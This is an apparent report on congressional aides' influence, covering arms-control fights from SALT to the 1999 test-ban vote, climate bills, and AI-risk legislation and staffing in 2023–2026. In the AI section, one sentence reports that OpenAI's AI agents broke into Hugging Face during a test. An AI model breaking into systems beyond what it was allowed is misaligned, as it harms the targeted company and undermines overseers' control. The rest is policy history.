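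The amendment was only a request, but negotiators now knew that an unequal treaty would have trouble in the Senate. In 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. It is hard to say how much the aides contributed to this. Jackson held his views about the Soviet Union before he met Perle, but he needed someone to turn them into an argument about launchers.

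SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, kept the equal ceilings, but Jackson still opposed it. He objected that the Soviet Union could keep about 300 very large missiles with no American equivalent, and that the treaty did not count a new Soviet bomber. Perle says that Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon and Ford, later persuaded himself that his differences with Jackson were only tactical. Perle evidently thought they went deeper. If they did, Jackson was unlikely to support a treaty just because it had better numerical limits.

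The Senate never voted on SALT II. The Christian Science Monitor's book review *Ten essays look at Scoop Jackson's national-security battles* says Jackson's criticism helped to block it, while the Wilson Quarterly's *Au Revoir, Arms Control* attributes the failure to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The treaty was already in trouble a few days before the invasion, when the Armed Services Committee, on which Jackson sat, adopted a report against it by 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining. The invasion ended whatever chance remained. Although the opponents prevented ratification, Presidents Carter and Reagan observed the treaty's limits until 1986.

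### How Helms held the test ban in committee

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and inspections of suspicious sites. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. President Bill Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later.

Jesse Helms, who had set the conditions on Soviet aid in 1991, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, he refused to consider the test ban until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, the Kyoto climate treaty and changes to a missile defence treaty. Clinton submitted neither, and the test ban sat in committee for two years.

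Few senators minded. Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition that supported the treaty, explains in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo took up most of the first half of 1999. Many people on both sides also put off preparing for a debate because they didn't expect one.

### Gathering votes in private

Some opponents did prepare. Richard Lowry described their campaign in an article for National Review, and one of the senators involved had it reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999). Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, began hosting meetings of aides who opposed the treaty in February 1999. The aides remembered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved two years earlier after Trent Lott, the Republican leader, abandoned its opponents at the last minute. This time they wanted Lott's support from the beginning.

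In late April Kyl, Helms and Paul Coverdell, a Georgia Republican, went to see Lott, who told them he opposed the treaty but would decide nothing until he knew how many Republicans agreed. Kyl and Coverdell started counting in May. They needed 34 votes to block the treaty. They left out 15 to 20 senators who might support it or tell someone about the count.

| Date in 1999 | Senators against the treaty |
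|---|---|
| Early May | 24 |
| 14 September | 34 |
| 22 September | 38 |
| 30 September | 42 |
| 7 October | 45 |
| 13 October (the vote) | 51 |

Kyl's staff wrote briefing books for other offices. Two retired officials from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory flew in from Hawaii to answer senators' questions. The most effective visitor was James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and of energy. He spoke to a lunch of Republican senators and then spent half an hour alone with Susan Collins of Maine, who had been wavering. Lott later said that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone, according to *The Right Thing for Our Country*, a report by Matthew Rees in the Washington Examiner. The report gives a slightly higher count for the end of September, 44.

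The opponents had disagreed about whether to keep the treaty in committee indefinitely or defeat it quickly. Kyl and Coverdell came to favour a quick vote. They expected Republicans to become more nervous as the 2000 election approached, and they remembered how well the White House had campaigned for the chemical weapons treaty once it got started.

Lowry and Rees both wrote for conservative magazines and relied heavily on the winners. They give senators most of the credit and don't name the aides who ran the meetings and wrote the books. One senior aide whose name is known, the retired admiral James "Bud" Nance, directed Helms's committee staff. He died in May 1999, according to an obituary in the Congressional Record, and the counting had barely begun by then. The episode is therefore good evidence of what a prepared staff can do, but weaker evidence that any one aide's long service mattered.

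### Why the treaty's supporters learned too late

The treaty's supporters campaigned in public. Polls showed that 70 to 80 percent of Americans favoured it, and newspapers had published more than 120 editorials for it and fewer than ten against. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter demanding hearings. In September Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and obstruct other business until the treaty got a debate. But the Democrats could not learn from any of this how particular Republicans would vote.

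On 22 September Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, met the Democratic leaders, and they decided that Lott was unlikely to call a sudden vote. By then Kyl had 38 senators on his side. About a week later Lott offered a vote within days, and on 1 October the Democrats accepted a slightly longer schedule. Accounts differ on whether the White House agreed to this or advised them to refuse.

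Some Democratic aides suspected a trap. But their side had demanded a vote so loudly that refusing one would have looked foolish, and another two years in committee seemed almost as bad as defeat. They also thought many Republicans were still undecided, as many had been on the chemical weapons treaty.

The White House had never put a senior official in charge of winning votes for the treaty. Michael Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, complained that the administration had spent two years avoiding the Republicans most likely to help, such as Richard Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici. All three had come out against the treaty by the end of the first day of debate. Lugar said that even for senators on the national security committees, the treaty had been "floating on the periphery of our concerns".

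Once the Democrats saw they would lose, they tried to delay the vote, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a postponement. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, told Lott he would object. A simple majority could still have refused to take up the treaty, but every Republican voted with Lott, including the four who supported the treaty. On 13 October the Senate rejected it 48 to 51, which left it 19 votes short.

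Without Kyl's campaign, the test ban treaty would probably have stayed in Helms's committee instead of being rejected. The campaign may also have prevented the Senate from approving it later, since 29 Republicans had voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and the test ban needed only 22 Republican votes.

### The argument over warheads

The opponents mainly worried that American weapons might stop working. Six former defence secretaries, including Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote that confidence in the stockpile would "inevitably decline" without tests. Kyl explained why in his opening speech, printed in the Congressional Record of 8 October. Designers had expected each warhead to last about 20 years, and the government had always replaced old designs before ageing became a serious problem. The treaty would ban the tests needed to develop new designs, so the government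 would have to maintain the old warheads with new parts. But manufacturing methods had changed since the warheads were built, environmental rules had banned some of the original chemicals and the records were incomplete, so a new part might not behave exactly like the old one.

The secretaries pointed to the Navy's torpedoes, which the Navy had not tested properly before the Second World War because it lacked the money. For almost two years of the war, many of the torpedoes passed under enemy ships or failed to explode.

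Kyl also cited a government finding that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that appeared after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem.

Kimball answered that inspectors find ageing parts by taking sample warheads apart rather than by exploding them. A 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories had counted about 830 defects between 1958 and 1993, fewer than 1 percent of which were found by nuclear tests. Both sets of figures may be right, because Kyl counted designs and Kimball counted defects, and a single defect can disable a whole design. But nearly all the tests that found something involved weapons that had entered service before 1970 and had since been retired, so Kyl's figure was a poor guide to the arsenal of 1999.

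Clinton had also promised six "safeguards". One was a research programme costing $4.5 billion a year to maintain warheads without testing. Another was that the President would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. The three laboratory directors testified on 7 October that there was no guarantee the research would succeed, and opponents quoted them the next day. The directors then said in a statement that they were confident in the programme if Congress fully funded it. By then, most of the senators Clinton needed had made up their minds.

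Later events have mostly favoured the supporters' view of reliability. The United States exploded no nuclear weapon in the 25 years after the vote, and the laboratory directors kept certifying the arsenal. Kyl had cited an estimate that the plutonium cores in some warheads would last 35 years. In 2006, independent scientists who reviewed the laboratories' research concluded that most would last at least 100.

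### The argument over cheating

The opponents also argued that other countries could cheat. The smallest nuclear explosions escape detection, and a country could muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity. In *Why the Senate Rejected the CTBT and the Implications of its Demise*, Kyl (2000) added that a government could declare up to 50 square kilometres off limits to inspectors. Inspections also needed approval from 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council. Kyl feared that the United States would obey the treaty strictly while others learned something useful from small secret tests.

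Supporters conceded that some tests would go unnoticed, but replied that a designer would learn too little from a test below a few hundred tons about how a modern thermonuclear weapon performs. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), answering Kyl when the treaty was again under discussion, pointed out that the treaty placed monitoring stations inside Russia and China, including in places the United States could not reach alone. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a country could learn from a very small explosion, and few senators could settle that question in 12 days.

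Later evidence on this point is mixed. The unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. But in 2019 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably carried out very small tests, which Kyl's side had warned about.

Kyl thought the treaty would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A country can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. He also said that the American halt to testing in 1992 had not stopped India, Pakistan, China, France or Russia from testing. (Russia does not belong on that list, because the last announced test there was in 1990, under the Soviet Union.) Supporters answered that the treaty would at least make it harder to develop the compact, powerful warheads that fit on long-range missiles.

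Kyl rejected the complaint that the process was unfair. He correctly noted that the Senate had heard more than 30 witnesses and that any senator could have objected to the schedule. But the Senate had held 19 days of committee hearings on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons, and the Foreign Relations Committee held only one of that October's hearings on the test ban.

### Republican aides on climate

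Andrea Spring worked for the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2009, while the Democrats were writing their cap-and-trade bill. She told Roll Call that an aide could spend years without enacting major legislation, and that oversight and "not enacting legislation" were very important too. In her first job, at a magazine, she had liked having a physical product to show for each month's work, which an aide rarely has when her side wants no bill passed.

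That makes Spring's influence especially hard to judge. Her party lost in committee and again on the House floor, and the bill then died in the Senate, where she didn't work. Her research may have helped Republican senators, but so many of them already opposed the bill that it would probably have failed without her.

Karen Billups, chief counsel for the Republicans on the Senate energy committee, had worked on energy for about 20 years, including four as a lobbyist for the power company Entergy. Other staff tested their ideas on her because she remembered earlier efforts. She said many energy disputes divide regions rather than parties, and she did not see her job mainly as opposition. She got on well with the Democrats' staff.

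Andrew Wheeler rose higher than either of them. He spent more than a decade working for Inhofe, who called man-made global warming a hoax, and became staff director of the Senate environment committee. He later lobbied for a coal company and then ran the Environmental Protection Agency in the later part of Donald Trump's first term. Unlike Inhofe, Wheeler said at his confirmation hearing that climate change was a huge issue that needed a global response, but not the greatest crisis.

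Like Kenneth Myers III, Wheeler later ran an agency he had once overseen. Under Wheeler, the EPA replaced the Obama administration's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants with a much weaker rule. A federal appeals court struck down the weaker rule on the last full day of Trump's term.

### Why blocking takes fewer senators

With all 100 senators present, 34 can defeat a treaty and 41 can block most bills by filibuster. Opponents also don't have to agree on their reasons. One senator could vote against the test ban because he doubted the monitoring and another because she wanted new warheads, while its supporters needed 67 votes for a single text.

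These figures somewhat exaggerate the opponents' advantage. In 1999 the treaty's supporters started with 45 Democrats and needed 22 of the other 55 senators, whereas Kyl needed 34 of them, so by that count his job was harder. Being able to choose the timing helped him at least as much, because Helms could hold the treaty until Kyl had enough votes. If Kyl had found only 30, he could have kept waiting, and the treaty would still have been unratified.

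The same rules hinder opponents of regulation when they want to pass a law of their own. In 2005 Inhofe's committee considered Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's plan to extend the acid rain trading system to other pollutants. The committee split 9–9, partly because several members refused to support a bill that left out carbon dioxide, and the plan never reached the floor.

Opponents of a bill also have to defeat it in every Congress, because its supporters need to pass it only once. A treaty stays with the Senate from one Congress to the next unless the Senate returns it, so the test ban treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee even after the Senate rejected it. No president since Clinton has brought it to another vote.

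### When opponents improved an agreement

Opponents tended to improve an agreement when they expected some version of it to pass. James McClure, for instance, negotiated several of his amendments into the 1978 export bill. In 1997 Clinton's officials attached about two dozen conditions to the chemical weapons treaty to satisfy sceptical Republicans, and enough of them voted for it that it passed. Jackson's demand for equal levels probably also made later treaties easier to defend, although he opposed the first treaty that met this demand.

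Perle helped produce a treaty that he might once have been expected to oppose. In 1981, as a Pentagon official under Reagan, he championed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Many supporters of arms control thought he had designed the offer to be refused. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much the same terms in 1987, Perle backed the resulting treaty, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5.

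In the test ban debate, opponents used their knowledge only to stop the treaty. Lott's schedule allowed each party one amendment, which suited Helms because he did not want conditions to make the treaty acceptable, as they had with the chemical weapons treaty. Schlesinger had criticised the ban for being permanent, and a longer debate might have explored a regular review or an easier way to withdraw.

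Kyl did bargain in 2010, when President Barack Obama asked the Senate to approve New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range weapons. HuffPost credited the 1999 victory with lifting him into the Republican leadership, and Obama's officials badly wanted his support. Kyl pressed them to spend more on the weapons laboratories and factories, and they raised their planned spending to about $85 billion over ten years. He voted against the treaty anyway, but the Senate approved it 71 to 26.

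## AI risk staff in Congress, 2023–2026

Few congressional aides worked on severe harms from AI before 2023, and those who do so now have not yet had to keep the subject alive through a period of low interest. By late 2026 it was one of the most prominent issues in Washington. In April Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked experts at a House roundtable whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). That summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. In September a departing researcher at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, warned that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Dozens of members were soon promoting new proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.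 Aides are drafting bills and finding allies while the subject is popular, and nobody knows how much of their work would survive if interest faded.

### Who does the work

In October 2026 no aide employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, published by the AI news site Transformer. The first likely exception was an AI fellow whom Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring to join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI when it comes up, but as one of several subjects. In June Moran had introduced a bill to make companies that build the most capable AI systems report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he has less access to those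 committees' specialists than some members do.

Most technical knowledge in Congress comes from those committee specialists. They write briefings, which aides in members' own offices adapt to what each member cares about. Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) names several staffers who did this work when Congress first took up AI seriously. Some were long-serving, though they had worked mostly on other issues. Michael Kuiken, who handled AI for Senate leader Chuck Schumer, had spent more than 12 years with the Armed Services Committee and six as Schumer's national security adviser. Rafi Martina had worked for Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Intelligence Committee, for more than eight years.

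Alan McQuinn came closer to being an AI specialist. He had covered technology for the House Science Committee's Democrats since 2019 and helped draft the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinated federal AI research. But the group was already changing. Richard-Duane Chambers was leaving the Senate Commerce Committee for a federal agency, and the committee had not yet chosen his replacement. Stuart Styron had spent more than five years with Representative Anna Eshoo, who retired at the start of 2025. The list is three years old and covers only Democrats, so it is more useful for showing what kind of people do this work than who does it now.

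Outside organisations pay for many of the other experts. Courtney Gibbons, a mathematician on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, was helping the Senate homeland security committee draft AI legislation in 2023. TechCongress, a nonprofit founded about a decade ago, had placed 140 technologists in congressional offices before another 16 started in early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies.

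TechCongress fellowships last a year, and the host office gets the fellow's work free without committing to hire them afterward. Travis Moore, the former House aide who founded the programme, says that two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofit work, but many of those jobs are outside Congress. Victoria Houed, for example, spent her fellowship in the Speaker's office, then worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department and later helped start a nonprofit. Leonard Weiss and Pete Wyckoff both came to Congress on one-year fellowships and stayed because a senator gave each of them a permanent job.

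### Who pays for the fellows and briefings

Critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A fellow from the industry might be less willing to burden a former employer. A funder's views could have the opposite effect, making a fellow more worried about extreme dangers than the average expert. Much of Horizon's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which also pays for research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk.

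Moore defends his programme by saying that Congress is "the first branch of government, and that expertise needs to live in-house". That is a good argument for having technologists on staff, but it doesn't settle who should pay them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers privately funded fellowships broadly useful, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for this when it "can just hire it itself".

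An office without its own AI expert often learns about AI from the companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. The foundation runs a fellowship for conservative staff and helps run a network for senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Even programmes meant to educate policymakers can therefore pass on the industry's views.

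Schumer gave company executives unusual access in 2023 through nine meetings on AI for senators, which he closed to the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the bills that followed failed partly because this secrecy kept outsiders from learning why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

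Congress used to get advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment. The office, created in 1972, wrote about 750 reports in 23 years under a board of legislators drawn evenly from both parties. Republicans closed it in the 1990s to shrink the government. It cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though Meta and Google also lobby on many other issues. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a technology assessment team in 2019. The team, which Kosar calls "better than nothing", has since grown from 49 people to more than 100.

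Industry money also reaches members directly. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, the investigative news outlet The Lever reviewed campaign records and found that the five members of a House Democratic commission on AI had received outsized support from political committees, executives and investors linked to the industry. Donations don't prove that a member changed position. But a company that wants to influence AI legislation probably has better ways than a fellowship, since a fellow advises a single office for a year.

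### What the Great American AI Act would require

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft's four parts covered the most advanced AI systems, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

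Published accounts credit the two members rather than their aides. Obernolte has unusual technical knowledge for a member. He entered AI contests as a teenager, studied at Caltech and earned a master's degree at UCLA before starting a video game company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). He could probably have made more of the technical choices himself than most members, so his staff's contribution is harder to judge.

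The drafters also had existing texts to work from. Lawyers at the firm DLA Piper thought the rules for advanced AI drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had led a bipartisan House task force on AI. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) describes a separate package of AI proposals from both parties that the two had introduced in April.

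The strictest rules in the June draft apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained one of the most capable models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would first have to publish a plan for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts dangerously without meaningful human oversight.

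Before releasing a new model, the company would have to disclose which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did about them. Every six months it would hire a licensed independent auditor to check whether it was following its own plan, and the auditor would have full access to its records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft also protects employees who report problems.

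The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supervise all this. The center is a Commerce Department office that now tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies. The draft would establish it in law and give it $300 million over three years. The disclosure and audit rules would then expire unless Congress renewed them. Aides would have a fixed date to prepare for, but the audits would stop if members had lost interest by then.

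### Objections to the draft

The biggest dispute is over state law. For the same three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. The draft would also replace the three states' safety laws for advanced models with federal rules.

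Supporters want companies to follow one national standard. Critics reply that the most important safety decisions happen during development, which states could no longer regulate. The consumer group Public Citizen and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, were among the objectors. Two technology trade associations supported the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

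The draft also divided Democrats. Several endorsed it, but the leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu had partnered with Obernolte on the April package less than six weeks earlier.

### Why the authors split it up

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Obernolte and Trahan divided it into smaller bills and sent each to the committee that covered its subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, 11 bills by one count. These dealt with subjects such as federal research rather than the most disputed safety rules.

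The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It had five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Waxman-Markey had also begun. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, and licensed private organisations check whether the biggest companies have dealt adequately with catastrophic risks.

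Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that had developed and promoted this system of independent verification, praised the sponsors for including improvements from outside experts. The one further change it wanted was to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses early, rather than only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom was praising a bill based on its own idea, but its account suggests that the summer's consultation changed the text.

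In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. None of the bills had yet reached the House floor, and he called the process "frustratingly slow". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he, Trahan, Lieu and seven other representatives asked party leaders to act on AI legislation immediately. The House was about to recess until after the elections, and the Speaker sent members home a day early.

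Democrats then won both chambers. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which answers the main objection to the June draft. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

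Losing him would be risky for Trahan. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. President Donald Trump, who in September called fears about AI a "hoax", could also veto the bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold exactly 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives. The current version will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January.

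### A Senate bill whose sponsor left

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill on severe AI risks on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before he retired from the Senate. His cosponsors were the Kansas Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy called Romney's bill the first federal bill for robust oversight of the most advanced AI.

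The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations that were either general-purpose or designed for dangerous fields such as biology and nuclear technology. It also covered data centres that could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest of these would take between 11 and 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations. Both numbers match the reporting thresholds in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so the drafters probably borrowed them.

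A developer would have had to test a model before releasing it, using an evaluation designed by the office. The test would compare what someone could do with and without the model, but only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The office could take up to 90 days to review the results. If it found that the developer had not reduced these risks enough, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

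| | Romney bill, 2024 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Companies with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous action |
| Before release | Company runs a test designed by the government | Company publishes its own risk assessment |
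| Outside check | Possible government review of up to 90 days | Licensed private auditors every six months |

The Los Angeles Times called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed, but Romney's bill was arguably stricter in one respect, because it would have let officials block a release after an ordinary review. It was narrower in other respects, and did not address AI systems that act dangerously on their own. According to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors also promised companies a presumption of approval.

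Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion", which was realistic given how little time was left. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, records only the bill's introduction. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. All four cosponsors stayed in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced it.

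The sponsors' announcement doesn't name the aides who wrote the bill. Romney's personal staff had to find other jobs in January 2025, but aides to the other four senators could have stayed and kept the text. The bill's findings cite a September 2023 hearing on national security threats from technology. Hassan chaired the subcommittee that held it, and Romney was its senior Republican. The hearing record is still available to anyone who wants to try a similar bill.

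Similar ideas have returned. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim support a bill for a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is working on a bill that would have government experts help test models for nuclear and biological risks. Either could owe something to Romney's draft. But many people have proposed testing AI models and giving the job to the Commerce Department, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence. The evidence would be stronger if a later bill repeated, in similar wording, Romney's comparison with what a person could do unaided.

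A milder bill from the same Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act, did better. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in 2024 to support voluntary standards and AI research. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, but a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, helped keep it out of that year's defence bill, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) recounts. Both sponsors stayed in the Senate and reintroduced it in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Their staying surely helped, as did broad industry support, which a bill that let officials block new models was unlikely to get.

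### The new majorities

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters in the November elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports the figures as 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. Since the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills or a nearby data centre than about catastrophic risk.

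The elections will also change who advises Congress. The majority party hires most committee staff, so in January Democrats will choose many of Congress's few AI experts. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*), which would handle a new FRONTIER Act. He belongs to the Democratic commission whose leaders rejected the June draft. Zoe Lofgren of California, another member of the commission, is expected to chair the Science Committee. She named AI as a priority in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

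Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican help. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations Democrats have promised, including ones into how Nvidia's advanced chips reached China and how the Department of Homeland Security uses technology companies' products. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents. Even if Trump vetoes every AI bill, committee aides can do useful work on investigations, because testimony and company documents can support a later law.

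In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. House caucuses have no staff budgets, so aides in members' offices will do most of this work, and nearly all of them also cover other subjects.

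### The dispute over an AI committee

Several Democratic senators want a separate committee for AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for one on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September. Luján argued that task forces and caucuses help members learn but cannot replace a standing institution that builds expertise and sustains oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His proposed committee would hold hearings and recommend policies without displacing the existing committees.

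In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a separate AI committee an issue in the contest for Democratic leader by asking both candidates for their plans on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer said he was working with incoming chairs on an AI agenda. When he won on 1 December, he had still not taken a position on a separate committee.

Senators who would lose some control over AI are less enthusiastic about the proposed select committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see details and that Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Cruz, the outgoing Commerce Committee chairman, said that moving AI out of his and other committees "makes no sense". He has an interest in the outcome, but he also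 said he hoped both parties could agree next year on rules for catastrophic risk.

In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. John Dingell made the same complaint about the climate select committee in 2007, and Nancy Pelosi ended that dispute by denying the committee the power to write bills.

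A committee of that kind could still pay for full-time AI specialists, whom almost no House member now employs. But it might take scarce experts away from the committees that write the laws. Existing committees could hire more specialists instead, though each would handle only its own part of the problem. According to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), House Democrats will settle many of their plans for select committees informally before the new House adopts its rules in January.

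## How the cases compare and where AI differs

In the main historical cases, aides spent from a few days to 13 years preparing for the decisive vote. These figures are rough, because some aides knew a subject well long before they had a bill.

| Case | Staff work before the vote | Sponsor's position | Public attention | Vote | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's equal-levels amendment, 1972 | About 3 years by Perle, longer by Fosdick | Armed Services Committee member | High | Senate, 56–35 | Later treaties set equal limits |
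| Nuclear export act, 1978 | Under 2 years | Glenn, subcommittee chair | High after India's 1974 test | House accepted the Senate text without objection | In force, with an exemption for India |
| Wirth's climate bill, 1988 | Under 1 year | Energy committee member | High during a hot summer | None | Parts enacted in 1992 |
| Acid rain trading, 1990 | 9 years | Mitchell, majority leader | High | Senate, 89–11 | Fully running in 2000, little effect now |
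| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 | Days on the text, years on the subject | Nunn, committee chair | High, but hostile to foreign aid | Senate, 86–8 | Still running on a smaller budget |
| Campaign against the test ban, 1999 | 8 months | Kyl, first-term senator | Low | Senate rejected the treaty, 48–51 | Treaty still unratified |
| Waxman-Markey, 2009 | 13 years by Dotson | Waxman, committee chair | Divided with the recession and health care | House, 219–212; none in the Senate | Nothing became law |
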